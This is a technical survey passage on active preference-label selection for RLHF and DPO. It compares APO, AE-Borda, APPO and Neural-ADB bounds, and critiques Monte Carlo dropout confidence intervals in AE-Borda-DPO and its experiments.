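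Suppose a developer labels 1,000 pairs before launch, and the first response in each is on average 0.3 worse than the best available. The cumulative regret is 300, but no user saw those responses, so the developer's only expense was the labels. This developer cares about the gap of the finished policy for a given number of labels. Cumulative regret matters when a live product learns from its own users, who have to read the poor answers. Reducing the final gap can conflict with reducing cumulative regret, because comparing two mediocre responses may provide a lot of information while adding to the regret.

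Mehta and colleagues point out that measuring the suboptimality gap on the worst prompt is a stricter standard than measuring the expected loss over a known distribution of prompts. Nearly all the experiments with language models report win rates averaged over a test set. A policy can therefore have an excellent win rate and still have a large suboptimality gap.

### A pool in which random selection fails

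Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a pool in which a learner that samples prompts uniformly almost certainly ends up wrong on one of them. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, A and B, and A is always better. The reward is linear, meaning that each prompt and response has a known feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ and the reward is its inner product with an unknown parameter vector $\theta^*$. Only the difference between the two feature vectors affects the verdict:

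$$z_x = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B), \qquad P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(z_x^\top \theta^*)$$

The pool has $N$ prompts. All but one are alike, and the remaining prompt is the odd one out:

$$\theta^* = \alpha\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{common}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

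A's true advantage is $\alpha/2$ on a common prompt and $\alpha(-\tfrac14 + \tfrac34) = \alpha/2$ on the odd prompt. The three vectors point 60 degrees apart, with $\theta^*$ in the middle.

Now suppose the sample contains only common prompts and the annotator prefers A every time. These labels show that the first coordinate of $\theta$ is positive and reveal nothing about the second. The learner fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, with its length capped at $\alpha$, and the best fit puts all of that length into the first coordinate:

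$$\hat\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fitted advantage of A is $\alpha$ on common prompts, which is too large but has the right sign. On the odd prompt it is $-\alpha/2$, so the policy picks B and loses $\alpha/2$.

To make this outcome likely, Das and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $2\log(N-1)$, which gives A a winning chance of $1 - 1/N$ on every prompt. The probability that $T$ random draws all miss the odd prompt and all go to A is then

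$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{2T} \ge 1 - \frac{2T}{N}$$

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this is 98%. The loss of 9.2 on the odd prompt means that the policy confidently picks a response that would lose 9,999 times in 10,000.

The gap is "constant" only in a limited sense. The proof needs a budget far smaller than the pool, and Das and colleagues set aside the case where the developer can label every prompt. In a fixed pool, random selection will eventually reach the rare prompt, although with 10,000 prompts it takes about 6,900 draws to have a 50% chance of doing so. Averaged over the whole pool, the loss of 9.2 is less than 0.001 per prompt, which is too small to detect in a win rate. The example is a good reason to select actively only if the rare prompt matters more than the others, for instance because it concerns a drug overdose.

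Neither margin rule would have helped. After fitting the common prompts, the learner has a margin of 18.4 on each of them and 9.2 on the odd one. APL labels the pairs with the largest margins, so it would choose more of the common prompts. Both margins are also far above ADPO's threshold, so ADPO would give every pair a pseudo-label, and the one for the odd prompt would be wrong. The margin measures how strongly the fitted model favours a response and doesn't show that one direction has never been tested.

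### APO: label the pair in the least explored direction

Das and colleagues' remedy, Active Preference Optimization (APO), scores a pair by how uncertain its reward difference still is, given the pairs already labelled:

$$b_t(x,y,y') = \big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{H_t^{-1}}, \qquad H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \dot\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\theta_t)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

Here $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, and $\dot\sigma$ is the slope of the logistic function. Each labelled pair adds to the matrix $H_t$ along its direction $z_s$, which lowers the score of later pairs in the same direction. The slope gives less weight to pairs whose outcome was nearly certain, because their labels reveal little about the size of the reward difference. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible before there are enough labels.

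In each round, APO finds the highest-scoring pair of responses for every prompt, then sends the highest-scoring of these pairs to the annotator. After the last label, it averages the parameter estimates from all rounds, and its policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

On the pool above, two labels are enough. For simplicity, set $\lambda$ to 1 and leave out the slope, as APO's practical version does. At the start every pair has a score of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary and almost certainly a common prompt. Labelling it adds 1 to the first diagonal entry of the matrix. The scores are then

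$$\text{common: } \sqrt{\tfrac12} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{odd: } \sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac34} \approx 0.94$$

APO therefore labels the odd prompt next. If A wins both duels, the best fit lies halfway between the two feature differences, at $\theta^*$.

In this simplified form, the score depends on which pairs the developer has labelled, not on the verdicts. The developer could therefore choose the whole set before buying any labels and avoid the delays of labelling in rounds. This independence from the verdicts also means that APO succeeds here by covering different directions. A cruder method would do as well, because removing prompts with duplicate feature differences would leave only two prompts to sample from at random.

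The practical version fills each batch with the top-scoring pairs and updates the matrix only afterwards, so a batch may contain many near-copies of the same pair. Updating the matrix after selecting each pair would easily avoid this, since the update doesn't require a preference label.

### What APO's bound contains

With high probability, Das and colleagues prove, APO's suboptimality gap after $T$ labels is at most

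$$C\,\gamma_T\,\sqrt{S\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda\kappa d}\Big)\,\frac{\kappa d}{T}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is a limit on the length of $\theta^*$, and $C$ is a constant. $\gamma_T$ is the radius of the confidence region around the estimate and grows roughly as $S\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring $S$ and logarithms, the gap falls as $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

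The proof depends on how APO chooses pairs. When the policy chooses a worse response to a prompt, the estimated reward difference between that response and the best one must be off by at least the reward lost. That error is at most the radius of the confidence region times the pair's score. Because APO always labels the highest-scoring pair, no unlabelled pair on any prompt scores higher, and a standard inequality shows that the labelled scores must shrink as the matrix grows.

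The constant $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope the logistic function can have in the problem. It is about 10 if reward differences never exceed 2, about 150 if they reach 5, and about 22,000 if they reach 10. When one response nearly always wins, a label gives almost no information about whether its reward is higher by 8 or by 10. Das and colleagues believe the dependence on $\sqrt\kappa$ is unavoidable when the goal is to bound the loss in reward.

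This term makes the bound too loose to be useful in the paper's counterexample, although the direct calculation shows that APO handles the example easily. With 10,000 prompts, reward differences under the allowed parameters can reach 18.4 and $\kappa$ is about 100 million. After 100 labels, the factor $\sqrt{\kappa d/T}$ alone is about 1,400, while the loss APO needs to prevent is 9.2.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) add a lower bound in the version published the following year. When the actions form a $d$-dimensional hypercube, the gap is at least of order $d/\sqrt T$. APO matches this up to a logarithmic factor and the non-linearity constant, so no other selection rule could improve much on its rate in that setting.

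The 2024 version also includes experiments, which use a separate reward model and PPO instead of DPO. On film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 preference pairs chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. The APO policy trained with 10% of the pairs won 60% of comparisons against the best random-selection policy, which used 40% of the pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data with Gemma-2B, APO again won by 60 to 40. But for this test the researchers built a pool they expected to be hard for random selection, raising the share of nearly tied pairs from about 43% to 56%. The same reward model was also both the source of the true preferences and the judge.

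### AE-Borda: ask only where the best response is in doubt

APO may spend a label on two responses that are both clearly poor, simply because it does not know which is worse. AE-Borda, the theoretical algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, avoids this by asking how uncertain the value of the best response is. It first replaces the comparison of two responses with a score for one. The contextual Borda function is the chance that a response beats an opponent drawn uniformly from all possible responses:

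$$f_r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathrm{Uniform}}\big(f(x,y,y')\big)$$

If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their Borda scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, counting a response's duel against itself as an even chance. The response with the highest reward always has the highest Borda score, so a learner can find the best response by looking for the highest score. A response's score is also simple to estimate by dueling it against random opponents and recording how often it wins.

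AE-Borda estimates this function by kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts the score of a new prompt and response from similar ones it has seen. The regression also supplies a standard deviation, from which the algorithm computes an upper and a lower confidence bound. A round then has three steps:

1. For each prompt, take the highest upper bound of any response and subtract the highest lower bound of any response. Choose the prompt with the largest difference.
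2. On that prompt, choose the response with the highest upper bound.
3. Draw its opponent at random and ask the annotator which is better.

An invented example shows the effect of the first step:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Highest upper bound minus highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |
| Second | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |

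Response B's score is very uncertain on both prompts. B might be much better than A on the first prompt, but on the second it cannot be better than A even if its score is at the top of the interval, so there is little to gain from learning that score. AE-Borda therefore selects the first prompt and has B judged against a random opponent. The final policy chooses, for each prompt, the response with the highest lower bound recorded in any round.

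The resulting suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{L_1}{\sqrt T}\left(B + \Phi_T\sqrt{\log\frac1\delta}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\Phi_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations could give about the reward. With a linear kernel it grows as $d\log T$, so the gap falls at about the same rate as APO's. With the more flexible squared-exponential kernel it grows as $(\log T)^{d+1}$, with the dimension in the exponent. Constants aside, 10,000 labels then give a bound of about 8 in two dimensions and 400 million in ten.

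The other two symbols, $B$ and $L_1$, represent the assumptions. $B$ is a known limit on how sharply the reward and the Borda function can vary between similar inputs. Work in this area usually assumes such a limit only for the reward, and Mehta and colleagues could not derive one limit from the other in general. In their simulations, the Borda function was almost always smoother than the reward. Das and colleagues object that when the reward is linear, the Borda function is generally not linear in the same features. $L_1$ limits how much reward a policy can lose when its Borda score is close to the best. It can grow as fast as $\kappa$ because large reward differences barely change the chance of winning. APO's bound, by contrast, grows only with the square root of $\kappa$.

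On ten simulated reward functions with one-dimensional prompts and responses, AE-Borda had a lower median and maximum loss than both uniform sampling and a variant that chose the response optimistically but the prompt at random. The comparison with that variant isolates the benefit of choosing prompts.

### APPO: buy a label only above a threshold

Ji and colleagues' algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), addresses a different situation. Prompts arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner decides only whether each comparison deserves a label. One round works like this:

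1. A prompt arrives, and APPO draws one response uniformly at random as a baseline.
2. It picks the response with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the baseline.
3. It computes the uncertainty of this pair in the same way as APO, from the feature difference and the pairs already labelled.
4. If the uncertainty is at most $\Gamma$, it uses the pair without buying a label.
5. Otherwise it draws the first response afresh from the current policy, buys the label and updates both the reward estimate and the policy.

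The analysis adds an assumption that APO and AE-Borda do without. On every prompt, any response that is not the best must be worse by at least some positive amount $\Delta$. Ji and colleagues call this the minimal suboptimality gap, but it is a property of the responses and not of a trained policy, so "action gap" is a clearer name. With a linear reward, they prove that up to logarithmic factors

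$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \mathrm{Query}(T) \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Neither quantity grows with the number of rounds. After enough labels, APPO can answer prompts indefinitely without requesting another label or making another mistake. Ji and colleagues call the regret bound instance-dependent because it depends on $\Delta$, which varies between problems.

Each label requested for a pair above the threshold $\Gamma$ shrinks the remaining uncertainty by a definite amount, so there are at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ such labels. If $\Gamma$ is of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the estimation error for any pair below the threshold is smaller than $\Delta$, which is too small to make a worse response look best. Substituting this value of $\Gamma$ into the first bound gives at most about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels.

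This agrees closely with the bounds for APO and AE-Borda. If a policy's gap falls as $d/\sqrt T$, it drops below $\Delta$ after about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels. Any mistake would make the gap at least $\Delta$, so the policy then makes none. The regret is "constant" because the analysis assumes that every wrong choice is worse than the best one by at least $\Delta$, not because the policy learns faster.

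The threshold depends on $\Delta$, which is not known in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial would require labels that the query bound does not count. Their definition of regret is also generous because it leaves out the second response. APPO draws that response uniformly at random, so a user of a live system would see a poor answer beside a good one in every round.

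### Neural-ADB: a faster rate with a gap in its proof

Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace the strong assumption of a linear reward with a neural network in a method called Neural-ADB. It selects prompts much as APO does, but represents each response by the gradient of the network's output at its initial parameters. For each selected prompt, it pairs the response that has the highest predicted reward with a second one that has a high predicted reward, high uncertainty or both. It chooses the second response using either an upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible score for each candidate and takes the candidate with the highest score.

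They argue that learning which of two weak responses is worse contributes little to finding the best one, a criticism that applies to APO in particular. The rate they claim for the suboptimality gap is

$$\sqrt{\tilde d / T}$$

up to logarithms, where $\tilde d$ is an effective dimension that measures how varied the candidate pairs are. This would be an improvement of roughly $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ on the earlier methods.

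The proof does not establish the claimed rate. The rate requires the labelled pairs to spread over every direction of the feature space, but the proof relies on a condition that only bounds their spread from above. A learner that labelled the same pair $T$ times could satisfy this condition while exploring only one direction. Neural-ADB's features also have one entry per network parameter, and the theorem requires a network wide enough to have more parameters than there are labels. Since $T$ labels cover at most $T$ directions, some directions must remain unexplored. The claimed rate may still hold, but it needs a different proof.

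The experiments used artificial reward functions, with 20 features and 10 responses per prompt in the main setting. The version with an upper confidence bound usually had a smaller loss on the worst prompt than random selection, APO and AE-Borda. Verma, Lin and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### The four results side by side

The table omits logarithmic factors and the limits on the size of the reward.

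| Method | Main assumptions | What it chooses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO | Linear reward on fixed features, Bradley-Terry verdicts | Prompt and both responses | Worst-prompt gap of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ |
| AE-Borda | Reward and Borda function both smooth, with a known limit | Prompt and one response, against a random opponent | Worst-prompt gap of order $L_1 d/\sqrt T$ with a linear kernel |
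| APPO | Linear reward, known positive action gap | Whether to label, and one response against a random opponent | Regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ with $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels |
| Neural-ADB | Bounded reward, very wide network | Prompt and both responses | Worst-prompt gap of order $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, claimed |

None of these bounds shows how much better active selection is than random selection on an ordinary pool. If random pairs cover every feature direction reasonably often, the error under random selection also falls as $1/\sqrt T$, and the two methods differ only in the constant. The counterexample works because 9,999 of its 10,000 prompts point in the same direction. Before labelling anything, a developer can check a real pool for this problem by computing the feature differences and looking for directions that only a few pairs cover.

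### Where language models break the assumptions

APO and APPO rely on features that stay fixed throughout labeling. Das and colleagues suggest taking them from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed, so that learning the reward means fitting one new layer. DPO normally changes the whole network, so a matrix built from the features of early rounds no longer describes what the current model has learned. The later *ActiveDPO* (2026) criticizes existing approaches for either lacking strong theory or depending on restrictive assumptions such as a linear reward. In theory, a wide enough network removes the need for a linear reward, but the width that *Neural Dueling Bandits* requires grows polynomially with the number of labels, among other quantities.

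Even when the features are fixed, there are too many of them for a developer to set a labelling budget from these bounds. Many 7-billion-parameter models have a final layer with 4,096 entries. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 62,000 labels, about the size of UltraFeedback, $d/\sqrt T$ is 16. For comparison, a reward difference of 2 already gives one response an 88% chance of winning. Reducing $d/\sqrt T$ to 0.5 would take 67 million labels, and APPO's bound with an action gap of 0.1 comes to 1.7 billion labels. These are upper limits and leave out constants, so a method could do far better in practice.

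The positive action gap is the least plausible condition for text. The definition of $\Delta$ excludes exact ties, but near-ties can make it very small. A good answer and the same answer with one slightly weaker phrase may differ in reward by only 0.001, and the bound on labels grows with the square of $1/\Delta$. Few developers would mind if the model sometimes gave the weaker version, so a guarantee on the policy's remaining loss, like APO's or AE-Borda's, fits their needs better.

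The algorithms also search over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. A developer has to sample a few candidates instead, and any guarantee then concerns only the best of those. AE-Borda and APPO have a separate problem because they draw opponents at random, and a uniformly drawn string of tokens is gibberish. Any readable answer would beat it, so nearly all the Borda scores that matter would be close to 1 and the verdicts would provide almost no information. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and draw opponents from the reference policy in their version for language models.

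All four analyses also assume that a single known link function describes the noise in preference labels for every prompt. If the noise differs between prompts, as in Khorasani and colleagues' model, APO's matrix would overestimate the information from a label on a noisy prompt.

Finally, the bounds compare the learned policy with one that always gives the highest-reward response, but DPO does not aim for that policy. The usual objective in preference training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy (*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, 2025). Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and differ in reward by 1. With beta at 1, the policy that exactly optimises DPO's objective still gives the worse response 27% of the time, so its average reward is 0.27 lower than that of the policy used for comparison in the bounds.

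### Which methods carry over to DPO

APO and Neural-ADB learn a separate reward and use it to choose responses. AE-Borda also works outside the policy, estimating the Borda function by regression. APPO updates its policy directly, but it computes the updates from a separately fitted linear reward. So none of the four theorems covers a policy trained with the DPO loss.

There is one special case in which the gap closes. Suppose the policy is log-linear, so that the probability of a whole response is proportional to $\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta)$ with fixed features, and the reference policy has the same form with parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The normalising terms cancel within a pair, and the difference in implicit reward is

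$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = \beta\, z^\top(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $z$ is again the difference between the two feature vectors. The DPO loss is then an ordinary logistic regression on $z$, the same one that APO fits. APO's score measures the uncertainty of the implicit reward difference, and a developer can use it to choose pairs without training a separate reward model. A language model generates its responses token by token from features that change during training, so for real DPO this is at best an approximation.

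The published adaptations keep the selection idea, but the proof no longer applies to them. ADPO keeps APPO's threshold but replaces the uncertainty in step 3 with the implicit margin, so it no longer tracks which directions the labels have covered. AE-Borda-DPO stays closer to its source. It still looks for prompts where the optimistic and pessimistic values of the best response are far apart, but it has to get its confidence bounds from dropout in the policy network.

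## How can confidence intervals be put on a DPO policy?

AE-Borda chooses prompts by comparing optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best response's value, so it needs an upper and a lower bound for every candidate. But a policy trained with DPO gives each response a single probability, and hence a single implicit reward. AE-Borda-DPO, Mehta and colleagues' adaptation of the method to language models, gets the bounds by running the policy many times with different units switched off and measuring how much the probabilities change. These bounds can rank prompts from the first round, but nobody has proved that they contain the true value, and they widen quickly as responses get longer.

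### Opponents from the reference policy

AE-Borda scores a response by its chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random. This score is useless for text because the opponent would be a random string of tokens, which any readable answer beats.

Mehta and colleagues draw the opponent from the reference policy instead, which in their work is the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The score becomes

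$$f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\; \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

A careful answer might win 70% of the time against readable opponents, and a careless one 40%. For any fixed source of opponents, this win rate rises with the response's reward, so the best response still has the highest win rate.

The change also makes AE-Borda's separate regression unnecessary. An annotator compares a response with one from the reference policy, DPO trains on the annotator's preference, and the implicit reward gives an estimate of the response's chance of winning.

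### From dropout masks to a score for each prompt

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Mehta and colleagues leave it on, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. They add a dropout layer near the model's output, and each random set of zeroed units, called a mask, produces a slightly different policy. The layers below are unaffected, so they need to run only once per response.

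The calculation for one prompt goes as follows:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy and several opponents from the reference policy.
2. Compute the log-probability of every token under each mask. For token $t$, take the mean $\mu_t$ and the standard deviation $s_t$ over the masks.
3. Add up the tokens to get an upper and a lower bound on the log-probability of each response:

$$\ell^{\pm}(x,y) = \sum_t \big(\mu_t \pm c\, s_t\big)$$

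4. Convert these into bounds on the implicit reward:

$$r^{\pm}(x,y) = \beta\big(\ell^{\pm}(x,y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

5. Bound the chance of winning by setting the response's best case against each opponent's worst case, and the reverse, then averaging over the $n$ opponents:

$$f^{\pm}(x,y) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r^{\pm}(x,y) - r^{\mp}(x,y'_i)\big)$$

6. Score the prompt by the difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound:

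$$\alpha(x) = \max_y f^{+}(x,y) - \max_y f^{-}(x,y)$$

In the main experiments, $c$ is 4 and beta is 0.1. Two of the paper's printed formulas appear to contain errors that would affect an implementation. The formula for the standard deviation does not subtract the mean, so a token with a probability of 1% under every mask would get a spread of at least 4.6 instead of zero. The formula for the chance of winning scales the implicit reward by the symbol used elsewhere for $c$, and using 4 instead of 0.1 there would make every reward 40 times too large.

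### One prompt with two responses

In this invented example, the policy has generated responses A and B, and the only opponent has an implicit reward between −0.2 and 0.2.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 10 |
| Mean log-probability over the masks | −40 | −30 |
| Sum of the tokens' standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −44 | −32 |
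| Bounds on the implicit reward | −0.4 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Bounds on the chance of winning | 0.354 to 0.802 | 0.475 to 0.622 |

For A, the upper bound on the log-probability is −40 + 4 × 2.0 = −32. That is 12 above the reference policy's value, so the upper bound on the reward is 1.2. In A's best case, its opponent has a reward of −0.2, so the reward difference is 1.4, and the logistic function of 1.4 is 0.802.

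A has the highest upper bound and B has the highest lower bound, so the prompt's score is 0.802 − 0.475 = 0.327. If A's upper bound were 0.2, B would have the highest upper and lower bounds, and the score would fall to 0.147, however uncertain A's reward remained.

If the prompt ranks high enough, the annotator compares A, the response with the higher upper bound, with a randomly chosen response from the reference policy. The annotator never compares A directly with B.

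In each training step, Mehta and colleagues score 96 prompts this way, label one pair for each of the 32 highest-scoring prompts, and take one gradient step. They therefore label a pair for one prompt in three, which is much less selective than APL's one pair in sixteen.

### What dropout captures

Before the first label, the implicit margins are zero but the spread across masks isn't, so AE-Borda-DPO can use the spread to rank prompts in the first round. At that stage the spread reflects how firmly supervised training has fixed the model's wording. It can't show which preferences the model has failed to learn, because annotators haven't expressed any yet.

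In principle, the spread of predictions across several models can separate ignorance from a tie between two responses. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) train several preference models and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If two models both predict 50%, the result is zero, and a label would settle little. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the result is 0.53 bits.

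Whether dropout produces the right kind of disagreement is less certain. Take a single linear output that adds up contributions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ from the units before it. If dropout silences each unit with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i^2$$

With the dropout rate $p$ at 5%, as in the experiments, an output of 10 has a standard deviation of 0.23 if it is the sum of a hundred contributions of 0.1, and 0.73 if it is the sum of ten contributions of 1. The spread depends on how many units contribute to the output, and the formula does not include the number of labels. In APO, each label lowers the score of later pairs in the same direction, but under dropout a label affects the spread only by changing the weights, which can raise or lower it. All masks also share the same lower layers, so if those layers fail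 to distinguish two kinds of request, every version of the policy will make the same mistake and the policy will appear certain.

Mehta and colleagues tested their estimate on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The log-probabilities of incorrect answers varied most across masks. Those of correct answers varied less when the model favored answering, but considerably when it favored abstaining. The researchers conclude that the estimate is at least correlated with the model's knowledge, and they call for much more research. The test used the model before preference training, so it is evidence about factual knowledge rather than preferences. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. The log-probability of a nearly certain token can barely change, so unlikely answers will tend to vary more whether or not the estimate reflects the model's knowledge.

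### Long responses get wide intervals

A response's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so length causes a problem for its interval as it does for margins. Adding the tokens' standard deviations, as in step 3, makes the interval grow in proportion to length. This is correct only if the log-probabilities of all the tokens rise and fall together from mask to mask. If they varied independently, their variances would add, and the interval should grow with the square root of the length.

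Suppose every token has a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding the standard deviations over a 100-token response gives 5.0, whereas the total would have a standard deviation of 0.5 if the tokens were independent. With $c$ at 4 and beta at 0.1, the sum of 5.0 puts the reward within 2 either side of its mean. Against another response with the same mean and interval, the chance of winning could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. For two 20-token responses, the range is 31% to 69%. Selecting by this score will therefore tend to favour prompts that call for long answers and, within a prompt, to send the longest response to the annotator. In their check on *Jeopardy!*, Mehta and colleagues add variances instead of standard deviations, which would give the two 100-token responses a range of only 40% to 60%.

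*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, avoids choosing between these assumptions. It computes the implicit reward of the whole response under each mask, then takes the standard deviation of those rewards, which reflects how much the tokens' contributions vary together.

Separate intervals for two responses also exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better. Suppose three masks give one response rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and another response 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The first is ahead by exactly 0.5 under every mask, but intervals of one standard deviation around each mean would allow a lead from 0.1 to 0.9. To measure the policy's uncertainty about a pair, a developer should compute the spread of the difference directly.

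### Which guarantees are lost

AE-Borda's theorem limits the loss on the worst prompt. Its proof relies on confidence bounds that, with high probability, contain the true score of every response, and that tighten as labels accumulate. Bounds estimated with dropout are not guaranteed to have either property.

The adaptation searches only sampled responses, and it also changes the final policy. The theorem is about a policy that picks the response with the highest lower bound, but the finished model generates text like any other DPO model.

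AE-Borda-DPO also scores the prompts in a batch separately, so it risks the same redundancy as APL and APO. Melo and colleagues argue that this redundancy is partly why earlier attempts to select preference data by uncertainty failed to beat random selection. Their method adds a bonus for prompts in sparsely covered regions and updates the bonus after every pick. On two datasets of summaries, it needed 33% and 68% fewer labels than random selection, but these labels were used to train a separate preference model, not a DPO policy.

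### Ensembles and low-rank adapters

An alternative to dropout masks is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Mehta and colleagues considered this but chose dropout because it takes less memory. *RewardUQ* compares dropout on a DPO policy with three methods for explicit reward models: an ensemble of small output networks, a Bayesian output layer, and an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model.

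With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods predicted preferences about equally well. The predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the bounds by less than 1. The second figure is easy to overrate because it includes an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so an interval from 0% to 100% for every pair would score perfectly. No method was consistently best on a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. Dropout and the low-rank adapters scored better than the other two methods when training began from a general-purpose model, but the other two improved considerably when they started from a model already trained to score responses. *RewardUQ* does not test whether any of these estimates helps to choose which pairs to label.

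*POETS* (2026) builds an ensemble from implicit rewards. It gives the training responses different random weights for each policy, so a response may count twice for one policy and not at all for another. On molecular design tasks, the variance of the implicit reward across policies correlated almost perfectly with the squared error. This is much better evidence than exists for dropout, but the policies were trained by reinforcement learning rather than on preference pairs.

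Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, stay closer to DPO. They split a preference dataset into separate parts, train one low-rank adapter on each with a modified DPO loss, and treat the adapters' implicit rewards as independent estimates. To keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward, they use the lowest estimate, with a further penalty where ties are likely. The method does not choose which pairs to label, but its highest and lowest estimates could serve as the two bounds that AE-Borda-DPO needs. With a small labelling budget, splitting the data would leave each adapter little to train on. Four adapters sharing 512 labels, for example, would get 128 each.

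Adapters trained on the same data may disagree too little to be useful. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found this with explicit reward models, even when the adapters had different random starting points, and added a term to the loss to make them differ more. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), active learning with a full ensemble brought no significant improvement on human data. In a synthetic test, the ensemble's uncertainty was at best weakly correlated with its errors.

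### Tests on four datasets

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Mehta and colleagues compare AE-Borda-DPO with uniform selection in eight experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Models |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Conversations that test whether an assistant is helpful and harmless | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |
| SHP | Reddit posts and comments in 18 categories | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Haikus | 28,000 requests for a haiku with specific details | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
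| Jeopardy! | 217,000 quiz questions, each with a correct and a plausible wrong answer | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |

GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels during training. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the supervised model, judging each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second position.

Mehta and colleagues report that AE-Borda-DPO consistently had the higher win rate on HH, SHP and Haikus, especially later in training, and claim an improvement of over 13%. They acknowledge that the results are somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because training and labelling cost too much to run many random seeds, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

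Even a reliable gain would not show that choosing prompts had caused it. AE-Borda-DPO also changes the responses. It pairs the policy's most promising response with one from the reference policy, while the baseline picks both prompts and responses at random. The test also compares the policy with the supervised model, which is the same kind of comparison that AE-Borda-DPO collects labels for. A baseline that chose prompts at random but built the pairs in the same way would have separated the effect of choosing prompts from the effect of choosing responses. Mehta and colleagues included such a comparison in their simulations but not in these experiments.

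In *Jeopardy!*, a correct answer is better than an empty response, which is better than a wrong answer, so a good policy should abstain when it doesn't know. Neither method improved win rates significantly. Mehta and colleagues had expected this, since learning the names of the first two American presidents does not reveal the third. AE-Borda-DPO learned to abstain more often than the baseline on questions it would have got wrong. Both methods still abstained rarely, and almost never on questions they would have answered correctly. Mehta and colleagues attribute the low abstention rates to training on the model's own responses, which gives the developer no direct way to include pairs that teach abstention.

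### The variant for stored data

AE-Borda-DPO can't choose from an existing preference dataset. Supervised training on such a dataset normally uses the preferred answers, so a reference policy that had learned them perfectly would always produce the preferred answer, and every comparison with it would have the same outcome.

Mehta and colleagues therefore offer a second method, AE-DPO, which works with bounds on the implicit reward and needs no opponent:

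$$\alpha(x) = \max_y r^{+}(x,y) - \max_y r^{-}(x,y)$$

The maximum covers only the stored responses. For responses A and B in the example above, the score would be 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Chances of winning can't differ by more than 1, but rewards have no such limit, so long responses can affect this score even more. Mehta and colleagues concede that AE-DPO loses the theoretical guarantees of the Borda function, but they contend that little is lost because kernel approximations of neural networks have their own guarantees.

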